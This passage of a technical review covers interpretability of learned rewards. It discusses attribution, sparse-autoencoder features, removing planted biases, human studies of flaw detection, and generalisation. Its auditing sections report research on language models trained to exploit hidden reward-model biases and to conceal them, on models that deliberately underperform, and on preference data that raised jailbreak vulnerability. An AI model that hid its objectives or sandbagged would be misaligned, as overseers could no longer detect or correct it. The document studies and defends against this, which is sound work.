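In both models, the last MLP almost always had one of the ten largest shares. Nadaf also applied the weights to the state after every layer, to see when the gap between the two responses appears. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size only after about 90% of the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point after 64% to 78%, depending on the kind of preference.

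A block with a large share may not matter, because the network might reach the same score without it. To test this, Nadaf ran the network on the preferred response but replaced one block's output with its output from the rejected response, letting the later layers run as usual. If the shares indicated importance, replacing the blocks with the largest shares should have changed the score most. The table shows the rank correlation between share and change in score across all 64 blocks.

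| Kind of preference | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

The attributions did not agree with the interventions. In the helpfulness pair for Skywork, the last MLP had the largest share, 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP's output changed the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a missing late block, while all later layers depend on the first ones.

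Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the exact values mean little. The interventions are also open to doubt. Skywork's scores for the two responses in the helpfulness pairs differed by 6.4 points on average, but one replacement moved the score by nearly five times as much, so it must have done more than swap one response's merits for the other's. Mixing two texts may have put the network into a state that no real response produces, much as a blurred patch creates an image that could never occur in a game.

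Even a correct share would only show where the network computed the score, not which property of the response it depended on. To study properties, Nadaf compared internal states for contrasting texts and extracted a direction for each of six concepts. Moving Skywork's state one unit in the direction of agreement raised the score by 1.0. Confidence raised it by 0.77 and hedging by 0.71, although one would expect those two to have opposite effects. Perhaps all six directions contain something general that the contrasting texts shared. For Skywork, each effect was about 2.9 times the alignment between the concept's direction and the weights. One would expect this constant ratio if the program moved the state near the end of the network, where the score is a weighted sum by construction. In that case, the intervention adds little to what the alignment already showed.

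Nadaf also tested for biases directly. ArmoRM scored confident wording higher and Skywork scored it lower, but this comparison used only two pairs of texts. These tests covered ordinary kinds of responses and do not show that the models fail on unfamiliar ones.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, offer more encouraging evidence that researchers can use internal states to correct a reward. They measured five strong reward models and found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still distorted the scores. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and the order of answers. For simpler biases that come from spurious correlations, they applied a linear correction inside the trained network, using few labelled examples. They report that this reduces the targeted biases without making the reward worse, and that it works outside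 the distribution used to fit it. Other biases resisted linear correction. The method can only correct known biases, so developers need other methods to find them first.

### Breaking the internal state into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. If h is roughly f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ says how active it is, then

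r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + a constant.

Each feature changes the score by a fixed amount per unit of activation, w · dᵢ. A tester could sort the dictionary by this amount and look for features that should not affect the score, without naming any concepts first. The formula applies to the final state and is only approximate because the autoencoder loses some information. Nadaf's library includes the method, but the experiment is still a proposal.

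*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so the score comes from a small number of features. The model trains on ordinary preference pairs and needs no separate ratings for each quality. *SAFER* (2025) instead examines a reward model that has already been trained. It compares chosen and rejected responses to find safety-related features, keeps those rated most relevant, and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. This checks whether the features are useful for controlling what a reward model learns, which can't be judged from plausible labels alone.

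Feature labels need careful interpretation because they can fit more than one explanation of what a model rewards. *SparseRM* (2025) trains a small reward model on features from Gemma 2 9B and lists some of the features it uses for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. One is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks", which seems relevant to judging truth. Three others are labelled as negation or disagreement, joking and pranks, and concluding statements. The researchers take the four as evidence that the language model has learned to judge whether statements are correct. But a true answer to a question based on a misconception will often contradict the misconception, so a reward that favoured disagreement could also do well on this benchmark. Such a reward would fail on questions whose premise is true, so testing on those questions would help to distinguish the two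 explanations.

These features describe how reward models handle familiar preference data. They can suggest where a reward might fail, as with disagreement, but they do not show that it fails there.

### Whether removing a bias changes the policy

A correction to the reward matters only if it changes what the policy does. Jiang and colleagues, *RewardExplainer* and Nadaf all examine only the reward model, not a policy trained with it. Christian and colleagues warn that the low scores for groups of people could spread to language models trained with these reward models, but their experiment compares reward models and does not measure this.

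Pathmanathan and Huang used the original and repaired reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, to train policies with PPO, and to label pairs of responses for DPO. On a safety dataset, Gemini rated the responses obtained with the repaired model as slightly less harmful and about as readable. Their diversity rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the improvement to the removal of spurious correlations. However, the repaired model was also trained on 10% more data, and the controls in *RewardExplainer* show how much difference extra data can make by itself. A useful comparison would have been a policy trained with a reward model that had received the same amount of ordinary extra data.

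In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that removing a known bias changes a policy, although they did not use a separate reward model. They trained policies with DPO, where the reward is implicit in how much more probable the trained policy makes a response than the original policy did. To plant a bias, they altered the data for 5% of the prompts so that preferred responses showed a chosen trait, such as overconfidence, cheerfulness or avoiding conflict. The trained Llama 3.1 8B policies then showed the trait much more often.

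One of their remedies subtracts a penalty from the reward, r′ = r − λs, where s measures how strongly the response shows the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. The score s can come from a sparse autoencoder feature or a direction in the network. As in the robot experiments of Luo and colleagues, the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β), so the penalty also multiplies it by exp(−λs/β). With λ/β = 0.5, if one of two equally good responses scores 2 points higher on overconfidence, the penalty divides its odds against the other by about 2.7.

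The penalty substantially reduced the planted traits, as did two other remedies. One shifts the network's internal state towards the trait during training, so that the policy does not need to learn it. The other trains the policy with an added prompt to show the trait, then removes the prompt after training. Deleting the tokens that express a trait was less reliable for traits spread across a whole response. Every remedy worked better for some traits than for others.

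Bhalla and colleagues knew which bias to remove because they had planted it. A naturally occurring bias is harder to penalize precisely, since a feature that detects agreement would probably respond to sincere agreement as well as flattery.

They also used sparse autoencoders to look for problems that nobody had planted. They compared how active each feature was in the preferred and rejected responses of Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and kept the features that differed significantly. Some suggested that training on Dolci would weaken safeguards. Models were indeed more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, after preference training on Dolci than before it. Examining what familiar data rewarded thus led to a fault in the policy's behaviour under attack, before there was a reward model to explain.

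## Whether a reader who does not know the flaw will find it

Most of the researchers who exposed flaws in learned rewards knew roughly what to look for. Hwang and colleagues chose the colours of their cubes, Bhalla and colleagues planted the traits they later removed, and Kalra and Brown expected their CartPole reward to ignore the ends of the track. A developer checking a reward for misalignment usually has to find a flaw that nobody suspects, so the explanation has to make the flaw noticeable as well as include it.

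Researchers sometimes discover flaws this way. The gradient maps of the CoinFlipGoal reward surprised Michaud and colleagues and led them to discover its reward for a missing goal. But such successes don't show how many flaws the method missed. To measure that, someone has to plant flaws without telling readers and count how often readers find them.

### Planted flaws in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran this kind of test on image classifiers that estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. They planted a flaw by adding a signal to the training images of one class. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other signals were a stripe pattern and a blurred background.

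They then checked that each network had picked up the flaw. They added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes, and counted how often the network moved them to the class that went with the signal. A flawed network did so more than 85% of the time, and a normal one less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

The researchers tested TCAV, training-point ranking, and heat maps from four attribution methods. TCAV measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user defines. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an output.

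They scored the heat maps with an index of visual similarity. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Unrelated natural images score below 0.005. The table shows the results for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays.

| What the measure tests | Maps compared | Three of the methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether maps show a known flaw | Flawed network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
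| Whether a reader could miss an unknown flaw | Flawed and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Whether maps raise false alarms | Normal network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

High similarity is good in the first row and bad in the other two. The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it moderately when the network ignored it. A reader who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't be sure that the network relied on it. All four methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

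The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of untagged images don't reveal the flaw. But three of the methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the two networks' maps looked fairly different. Maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much. In any case, a reader with only one network would have no second map to compare.

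False alarms matter more in a search for unknown flaws, because the reader has to consider every feature. If a method wrongly flags a harmless feature 5% of the time, a reader who checks one suspected feature will rarely be misled, but a reader who checks 20 harmless features has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

TCAV was less prone to false alarms. It distinguished flawed networks from normal ones when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not when they tested only medically relevant concepts. The user therefore has to think of the tag or the stripes before TCAV can detect them.

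### What 200 participants concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a blinded study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions of a network that recognised dog breeds, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend deploying it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

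| | Not told, normal network | Not told, flawed network | Told, normal network | Told, flawed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method worked for participants who had not been told about the signals, because none led them to clearly reject the flawed network. Among participants who had been told, only those using TCAV rejected it, and only when the signal was visible. Heat maps left informed participants undecided even though they knew what kind of problem to look for.

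The results in the table are a little more favourable to explanations than this conclusion. Among participants who had not been told about the flaw, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of flawed networks from 4 to 3, differences the researchers report as statistically significant. With heat maps and TCAV, the median rating of normal networks stayed at 4, so these explanations seem to have raised some justified doubt. But participants could doubt a network without finding its flaw. A developer who rated a network 3 might deploy it anyway, and would not know what to repair.

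### How far this applies to rewards

These networks were classifiers, and a flaw in a reward function can be easier or harder to detect than one in a classifier. The signed gradient of a linear reward shows a feature's weight even on inputs where the feature is absent, but the gradient of a neural reward does not. The score display in Seaquest was an unusually easy case because it appeared in every frame, whereas only some of the X-rays carried the tag.

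A hospital tag should not affect an age estimate, so anyone who notices that it does can recognize the flaw. Rewards can also depend on a relevant feature in the wrong way, as the feeding robot's did, but this study did not include flaws of that kind.

For work on rewards, the study is probably most useful for what it shows about readers. Wehner and colleagues used programs in place of people in their experiments, and the REVEALE experiments apparently did too, so these experiments could not show whether people who don't know the flaw would notice it.

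### Evidence that the explanations contain the information

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the measures of similarity are hard to interpret and can't be compared across kinds of explanation. They replace the human reader with a second network, the detector, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a flawed or a normal classifier. The score is the detector's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance for any kind of explanation.

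For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe, or random noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 normal classifiers. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. On a dataset of simple shapes, the detector's accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, depending on the signal and the kind of explanation. Lists of influential training images were the most informative, followed by heat maps for the square and the stripe.

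The detector also did better than chance on images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes the signal had never accompanied, with an accuracy of 0.59 to 0.69 using heat maps and 0.71 to 0.86 using influential training images. An ideal heat map of such an image would highlight only the shape, whether or not the classifier was flawed, and in a simulation with ideal heat maps the detector did no better than guessing. The real explanations must therefore have differed between flawed and unflawed classifiers in subtler ways. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about a flaw in a form that people frequently can't perceive.

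This result is compatible with the blinded study because the two tested different things. Nobody told the detector what the flaw was, but it learned from explanations of 140 classifiers labelled as flawed or normal, and every flawed one had the same flaw. A developer who has one learned reward and doesn't suspect a flaw has no such examples. The developer could plant various flaws in other rewards and train a detector on those, but it might recognise only flaws similar to the planted ones.

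### People reading explanations of rewards

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah have tested explanations of rewards on people, although their participants had no flaw to find. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compares a broad range of formats, including direct information about the reward and abstractions, which group related features. Participants understood less and reported a higher workload when the reward had more features. Direct information worked well for simple and complex rewards, but participants reported a higher workload when they received full or nearly full information. Abstractions supported understanding better than every other format except direct information, and participants reported a lower workload with them when the reward was complex.

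*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) examined abstractions more closely. In one experiment, each square of a 5 by 5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1. A program merged the squares into one to eight groups and showed the groups as a heat map. The researchers measured each abstraction's distortion, the mean squared error when someone predicts each square's reward from its group. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and understanding in two ways.

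For the first measure, participants rank features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise orderings that the participant's ranking and the true reward share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the participant answers A, C, B. Both put A before B and A before C, but they disagree about B and C, so they share two of four orderings and the score is 0.5.

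The second measure asks participants for the best route they can find and computes

1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξᴴ)) / (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ⁻)),

where ξ\* is the best possible route, ξᴴ is the participant's and ξ⁻ is the worst. If these earn 10, 5 and −10, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment. Their understanding fell as distortion increased. The rank correlations were −0.83 and −0.97 for the feature rankings under the two rewards, and −0.68 and −0.63 for the routes. Workload rose with the complexity of the abstraction, but the relation was clear for only one of the two rewards. In a second experiment, with 47 people, the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained. Lower distortion was again associated with better feature rankings, but not with better routes, which Sanneman and colleagues attribute to the more complicated pictures.

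Sanneman's thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports a wider series of experiments that also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents they worked with. The same tension between complete information and workload appeared. This tension matters to a reader looking for an unknown flaw, because they can't tell in advance which information is safe to leave out.

An abstraction may explain almost everything about the reward and still hide its worst fault. For example, 500 of 1,000 scenes might have a reward of 0, 499 a reward of 2, and one, where the car runs over a lone dog, a reward of 10. If the program can use only two groups, putting the dog with the scenes worth 2 gives a distortion of about 0.06, while giving the dog its own group and merging all the others gives about 1.0. The program would therefore choose the first grouping, and the reader would see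 running over the dog as one of 500 scenes worth about 2.

The measures of understanding would not penalise this failure either, because they compare the participant's idea of the reward with the actual reward. Someone who correctly concluded that a reward encourages running over dogs would get full marks without having to say anything was wrong. Sanneman and colleagues also describe a reward as a weighted sum of features, so that participants can rank the features by weight. A neural network has no such list of feature weights, and the importance of a feature can change from state to state.

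Understanding an agent can require more than one kind of explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports an experiment in which 124 people learned about an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing which types of reward the agent expected, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

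### Hidden objectives in language models

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of a language model with a planted objective. They trained the model to exploit 52 reward-model biases that they had invented, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate even when it is inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide what it had learned and challenged teams of auditors to uncover its objective. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), not all of the teams succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

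The teams audited a policy rather than a reward function. Its hidden objective concerned what reward models supposedly prefer, but the teams had no reward model with those preferences to explain. The result is still relevant because the teams, unlike most readers of reward explanations, did not know the flaw in advance.

Kocher and colleagues also describe a related game in which auditors did worse. The auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly. Random labelling would get two or three right on average.

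Kocher and colleagues developed a method that gives auditors a starting point by comparing the trained model with the base model it came from:

1. A program runs both models on the same ordinary text, for instance the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web pages.
2. At every position, it subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the trained model's score, and keeps the 100 tokens that gained the most.
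3. It counts how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists and shows the auditor the most frequent ones.

The researchers tried this on an open replication of the 2025 model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the top tokens were variants of "AI". "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases, came fifth, and "chocolate" came eighth. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, although nobody had told the program what to look for and the model had been trained to conceal them.

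The researchers could match each token to a bias because they had the list of biases. They connected "math", for example, with a supposed preference for reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor who saw only "math" would know the subject but would still have to work out what the model does when it comes up. Kocher and colleagues say the tokens would give auditors a head start, and they call for tests in full auditing games.

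What a reader finds also depends on the text used for the comparison. Spanish or multilingual text revealed colour words, which relate to a bias that applies only to answers in Spanish. A set of mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor may miss a flaw that depends on a narrow context unless they happen to choose suitable text.

### When a good tool does not help the auditor

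*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger comparison of auditing methods that uses 56 language models with implanted behaviours. Some of the behaviours are subtle and others overt, and the researchers trained the models not to confess them. An AI agent audits each model with a chosen set of tools, so the researchers can measure how much each tool contributes to the agent's success.

Tools that did well on their own often failed to improve the agent's performance, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Cardozo and colleagues' detector and Adebayo and colleagues' participants differed in a similar way: the detector could extract information from heat maps, while the participants mostly could not use them. An explanation method may score well when a program checks whether its output contains the flaw, and still be of little use to an investigator who must decide where to look and what the output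 means.

In *AuditBench*, the investigating agent did best with tools that only observed behaviour, and the most effective of these had other language models write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examine a network's internals sometimes helped, but less. This is evidence for widening behavioural tests, at least for policies, whose behaviour an auditor can observe directly. It doesn't settle the question for reward functions, because an auditor can notice a suspicious score for an unusual response only if that response is among the inputs.

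Success also depended on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and models that were better trained not to confess were harder to audit. The detection rate for planted flaws may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for flaws that arise by accident. Nobody trains an ordinary reward model to hide its flaws, which could make those flaws easier to find, but they may also be less distinct than a planted rule about chocolate.

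### Comparisons, training data and proposed suspicions

These audits suggest that people find unsuspected flaws more easily when they have a way to narrow the search. For language models, comparing a model with its base model narrowed the search. A reward model's base is an ordinary language model that gives no reward score, so there is no base score to subtract. Developers can instead compare several reward models on the same inputs. Christian and colleagues did this when they ranked every possible one-word answer, and they found low scores for words that name groups of people. Comparing reward models will still not reveal a flaw that they all share.

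Access to the training data can also help, but it is not enough by itself. Seeing influential training images did not lead participants in a study by Adebayo and colleagues to reject flawed classifiers. But when Bhalla and colleagues systematically compared preferred and rejected responses in a dataset, they found a problem that nobody had planted.

A program can also suggest which flaws to look for. *RewardExplainer* does this for reward models and found six suspect mechanisms in one of them. There was no complete list of that model's biases to check against, so the number it missed is unknown. A version of the hidden-objective audit for reward models would involve planting several flaws in one and giving it to people who know only that something may be wrong.

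The closest test with people and learned rewards comes from robotics. Merker and colleagues have a robot search its demonstrations for features that the person may have neglected. The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated behaviour in which the feature did or did not matter. High variance suggests that the person neglected the feature. The robot then computes the most probable set of neglected features and tells the person, for instance, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop. Each subset of features is a separate hypothesis, so five features give 32 hypotheses and twenty give more than a million. A language model therefore helps focus the search on features that people are likely to care about.

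In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative new demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. The explanation showed them where to look, so they didn't have to discover the problem and only had to know what they wanted. This task suits people better than searching a heat map for something wrong.

The robot can direct people only to gaps that show up in the variance of their demonstrations. Merker and colleagues mention features that stay constant during training as one reason demonstrations can be incomplete. But their method treats low variance in a feature as a sign that the person attended to it. If every demonstration kept the same distance from a laptop only because the laptop was always in the same corner, the robot would probably infer that the person cared about that distance, and would not ask.

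## Predicting failures in situations not seen in training

A tester can use an explanation of a learned reward to predict its scores in new states if the explanation is correct for familiar states and the reward works the same way in the new ones. The second condition always holds for a linear reward, because its weights are the same everywhere. It can fail for a neural reward, even if the explanation is correct for every state in the training data.

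Mahmud and colleagues argue that a tester who checks explanations at training states can infer how the reward will behave in many novel situations. They compared learned and true rewards on states missing from the training data, and found that REVEALE made over- and underestimates less common. This shows that feedback on explanations improved the rewards, but it is weaker evidence that explanations help testers predict failures, because nobody recorded in advance which new states a reward would get wrong.

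### Three kinds of novelty

A situation can be new because familiar features appear in a new combination, because a feature takes a value it never had in training, or because something that matters is missing from the reward function's input.

A dog without a human is a combination of features not seen in training. If each feature contributes to the score independently, a tester can measure the contributions in a familiar state and add up the ones that apply to the new scene. If the features interact, the tester also needs to know how the dog's contribution changes when the human is absent.

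In LavaLand, the indicator feature for lava is 0 in every training state. Gradient descent on a linear reward changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value, so the lava weight stays at its initial value. An explanation can show this arbitrary weight at any state, and a tester who knows that lava is dangerous can object to it.

A neural reward is harder to check. Suppose l is the lava indicator and the network computes −20 · max(0, l − 0.5). The slope at l = 0 is zero, as if the network did not respond to lava, but the score at l = 1 is −10. Explanations that remove features from a scene also miss this penalty, because there is no lava to remove. The tester has to set l to 1 and look at the score.

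If the reward's input does not represent a feature, no explanation of the reward can show how it treats that feature. A car whose sensors report people but not dogs receives the same input for a lone dog as for an empty road, so the reward must give both the same score. A tester might notice that dogs are missing, but only by comparing the list of inputs with the world. Sometimes the input represents a consequence even if it does not represent the cause. In Michaud and colleagues' thought experiment, the object that removes all the goals leaves an image without goals, which a tester can have the reward score.

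An unfamiliar object in an image changes the input, so the network will respond to it in some way. But training did not determine that response, so the object is more like the lava than the invisible dog.

### A dog with no attribution under either reward

This example, which is not from the literature, shows how an attribution can miss the lone-dog failure when features interact. The intended reward for driving on is −10(h + d − hd), which gives −10 if a human, a dog or both are in the road. The flawed reward is −10h, and stopping scores 0 under both rewards.

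| | Intended, −10(h + d − hd) | Flawed, −10h |
|---|---|---|
| Score, human and dog | −10 | −10 |
| Signed gradient (h, d), human and dog | (0, 0) | (−10, 0) |
| Score after removing the dog | −10 | −10 |
| Score after removing the human | −10 | 0 |
| Signed gradient (h, d), empty road | (−10, −10) | (−10, 0) |

In the familiar scene, the dog's attribution is zero under both rewards, whether the tester computes it from the gradient or by removing the dog. Under the intended reward, the human alone triggers the full penalty, so the dog adds nothing. But the two rewards differ by ten points when the dog is alone.

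The information the tester wants is in the human's attribution, and a tester who looked only at the dog's weight would miss it. Removing the human from the scene leaves a lone dog, so building a lone-dog input by hand gives the same result as the fourth row of the table.

The intended reward also has the stranger explanation. Its gradient of (0, 0) suggests that neither the human nor the dog matters, so a sensible tester might reject it. Cosine similarity, which Mahmud and colleagues use for linear rewards, is not even defined for a vector of zeros. (They use ordinary distance for neural rewards, which avoids this problem.)

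LIME would distinguish the two rewards if it sampled all four combinations of human and dog equally. Its weights for human and dog would be (−5, −5) under the intended reward and (−10, 0) under the flawed one. But it would succeed by scoring the novel scene, because one of the four combinations is the dog alone. Another solution is to make "human and dog together" a feature, as Mahmud and colleagues do in DogWalk. The intended reward then becomes linear, with weights of −10 for the human, −10 for the dog and +10 for the two together, and the dog's weight is visible in any scene.

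### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann et al., 2025) directly tests whether a network's inner workings on familiar data predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data. Most of the experiments used 270 small transformers that labelled strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. None of the networks were reward models, but the problem resembles the lone dog case because the training data fit two different rules.

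Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also pair with an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but are not nested. A model that follows the equal-count rule labels all of these true, and one that follows the nesting rule labels them all false.

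All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 66 models accepted all of them, while 28 rejected at least 90%. The models differed in number of layers, number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero.

An attention head is one of several parallel parts of an attention block, and it determines how much information a token takes from each earlier token. Li and colleagues examined how much attention each head gave to each bracket when the model produced its label. In some heads, the amount of attention distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

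Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. The lack of such a head was weaker evidence that a model would not do so, because only 68% of the models that rejected most of the strings had one. Only three models rejected every string, so knowing that a model tends to follow the nesting rule is not enough to predict its answer to a particular string.

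The researchers also compared ways of predicting which models would follow the nesting rule. In the table, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

| Information used | Models held out at random | Models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

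If similar models have been tested, their training settings predict the rule better than attention does. Attention is useful when the combination of layers and weight decay is new, because the settings are then almost useless. A developer with a single learned reward is closer to the second case. However, Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules and designed their definition of a hierarchical head around one of them. A developer who had not thought of the nesting rule would not have known which pattern to look for.

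Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The training data fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only the second rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Some models had an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in sentences like those in training. Of these models, 76% followed the second rule, and they made up 85% of all the models that followed it. These figures imply that about two thirds of the 79 models followed the second rule, so predicting from the attention head was only moderately better than always guessing that rule.

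### Heads that predict a rule without carrying it out

A hierarchical head might predict the nesting rule because the model uses the head to apply it. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly. If the hierarchical heads implemented the rule, this should have made the models follow it less.

This happened in models with heads that always focused on the violations, the positions where too many brackets had closed. Most hierarchical heads instead focused on violations only if the last position was itself a violation, and otherwise on the remaining positions. On the unfamiliar strings, models with these heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the intervention, so the heads had been making the models follow the rule less, even though they predicted that the models would follow it. In the question-forming models, the same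 kind of intervention on the predictive heads made almost no difference.

A pattern can therefore predict behaviour without causing it, perhaps because it is a side effect of learning the rule. Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour on new inputs is a separate goal from finding causal mechanisms. They also cite contrary evidence from Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that causal features predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than non-causal ones. Applying a correlation found across many models to a single model can also be risky, because the side effect and the rule may not occur together in that model.

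Causal tests on familiar data can miss effects on unfamiliar data. Evening out the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. If a learned reward worked this way, a tester could disable a component, see no change in scores on familiar data and wrongly conclude that the component did not matter.

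### A shortcut that appears only on unfamiliar data

Eighteen of the bracket models followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected strings that began with a closing one. They cannot have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because their accuracy there was at least 99%. The shortcut gets every true familiar string right but only half of the false ones, which would have given an accuracy of about 75%.

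This is a direct counterexample to the assumption that a network works the same way on all inputs. A complete and correct account of how one of these models labels familiar strings would describe whatever routine gives the right answers on those strings, but it would give no reason to expect the first bracket to decide the label of an unfamiliar string. Predictions about unfamiliar strings based on that account would therefore be wrong.

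The attention test did not reveal the shortcut either. All 18 models had a single layer, and no single-layer model had a hierarchical head, so a tester could correctly predict that they would not follow the nesting rule. The tester would then naturally guess that they follow the equal-count rule, the only other one that fits the training data, but this guess would be wrong for a fifth of the 90 single-layer models.

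Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. Many single-layer models that ended up following the equal-count rule do seem to have used the shortcut for a time during training. The shortcut also survived only without weight decay, which tends to remove parts of a network that are no longer useful in training. Of the single-layer models, 18 of the 30 trained without weight decay used the shortcut, and none of the 60 trained with weight decay did. The researchers did not isolate the mechanism, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

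The experiment shows that a network can be nearly perfectly accurate on familiar data and still contain a dormant shortcut. It does not show how often reward models contain one, since they are far larger than these networks and are trained on more varied data. If the hypothesis is right, developers could look for shortcuts in versions of a reward model saved earlier in training, when a shortcut might still affect scores on familiar data.

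### Treating an explanation as a testable prediction

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations of a model could be used to evaluate it, including by anticipating failures that existing tests do not cover. The paper requires claims about how a model works to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

The main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man in it is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine translation. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men. Both interpretations fit every sentence like those in the training data, and both correctly describe the neuron as a cause. Only sentences about someone who is a doctor or a man but not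 both, such as a man who is not a doctor, can show which interpretation is right.

If the claim "this reward penalises driving at dogs" is true of the car's reward, driving on will score lower with a lone dog in the road than on an empty road. The flawed reward −10h fails this test because it scores both at 0. When an explanation is stated as a prediction like this, a tester can discover before deployment that it is wrong.

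Lee and colleagues compare four families of methods against their three criteria and judge that none meets all three. They rate sparse autoencoders as possibly predictive but not reproducible, partly because in a 2024 case, a feature for refusing requests that was found with chat data failed to generalise to ordinary web text. They judge that attention patterns fail all three criteria. This is a judgement in a position paper, not an experimental result, and it seems too harsh on prediction given what Li and colleagues achieved with attention in two artificial tasks. However, Li and colleagues needed large groups of models to establish how reliable their predictions were, and nobody has comparable groups of reward models with known failures.

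### Which states to query

If the reward is nonlinear, whether the tester sees the fault can depend on which state they choose. In the example with h and d, the dog's gradient is zero under both rewards in the familiar scene, but differs between them on an empty road. Driving data will normally contain empty roads, so the tester could distinguish the two rewards without building a new scene, but they would have to think of checking the dog's gradient in a scene without dogs.

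Both ways of picking states in REVEALE have drawbacks: random selection favours common states, and a tester's choice depends on what the tester already suspects. Mahmud and colleagues leave automating the search for critical states to future work.

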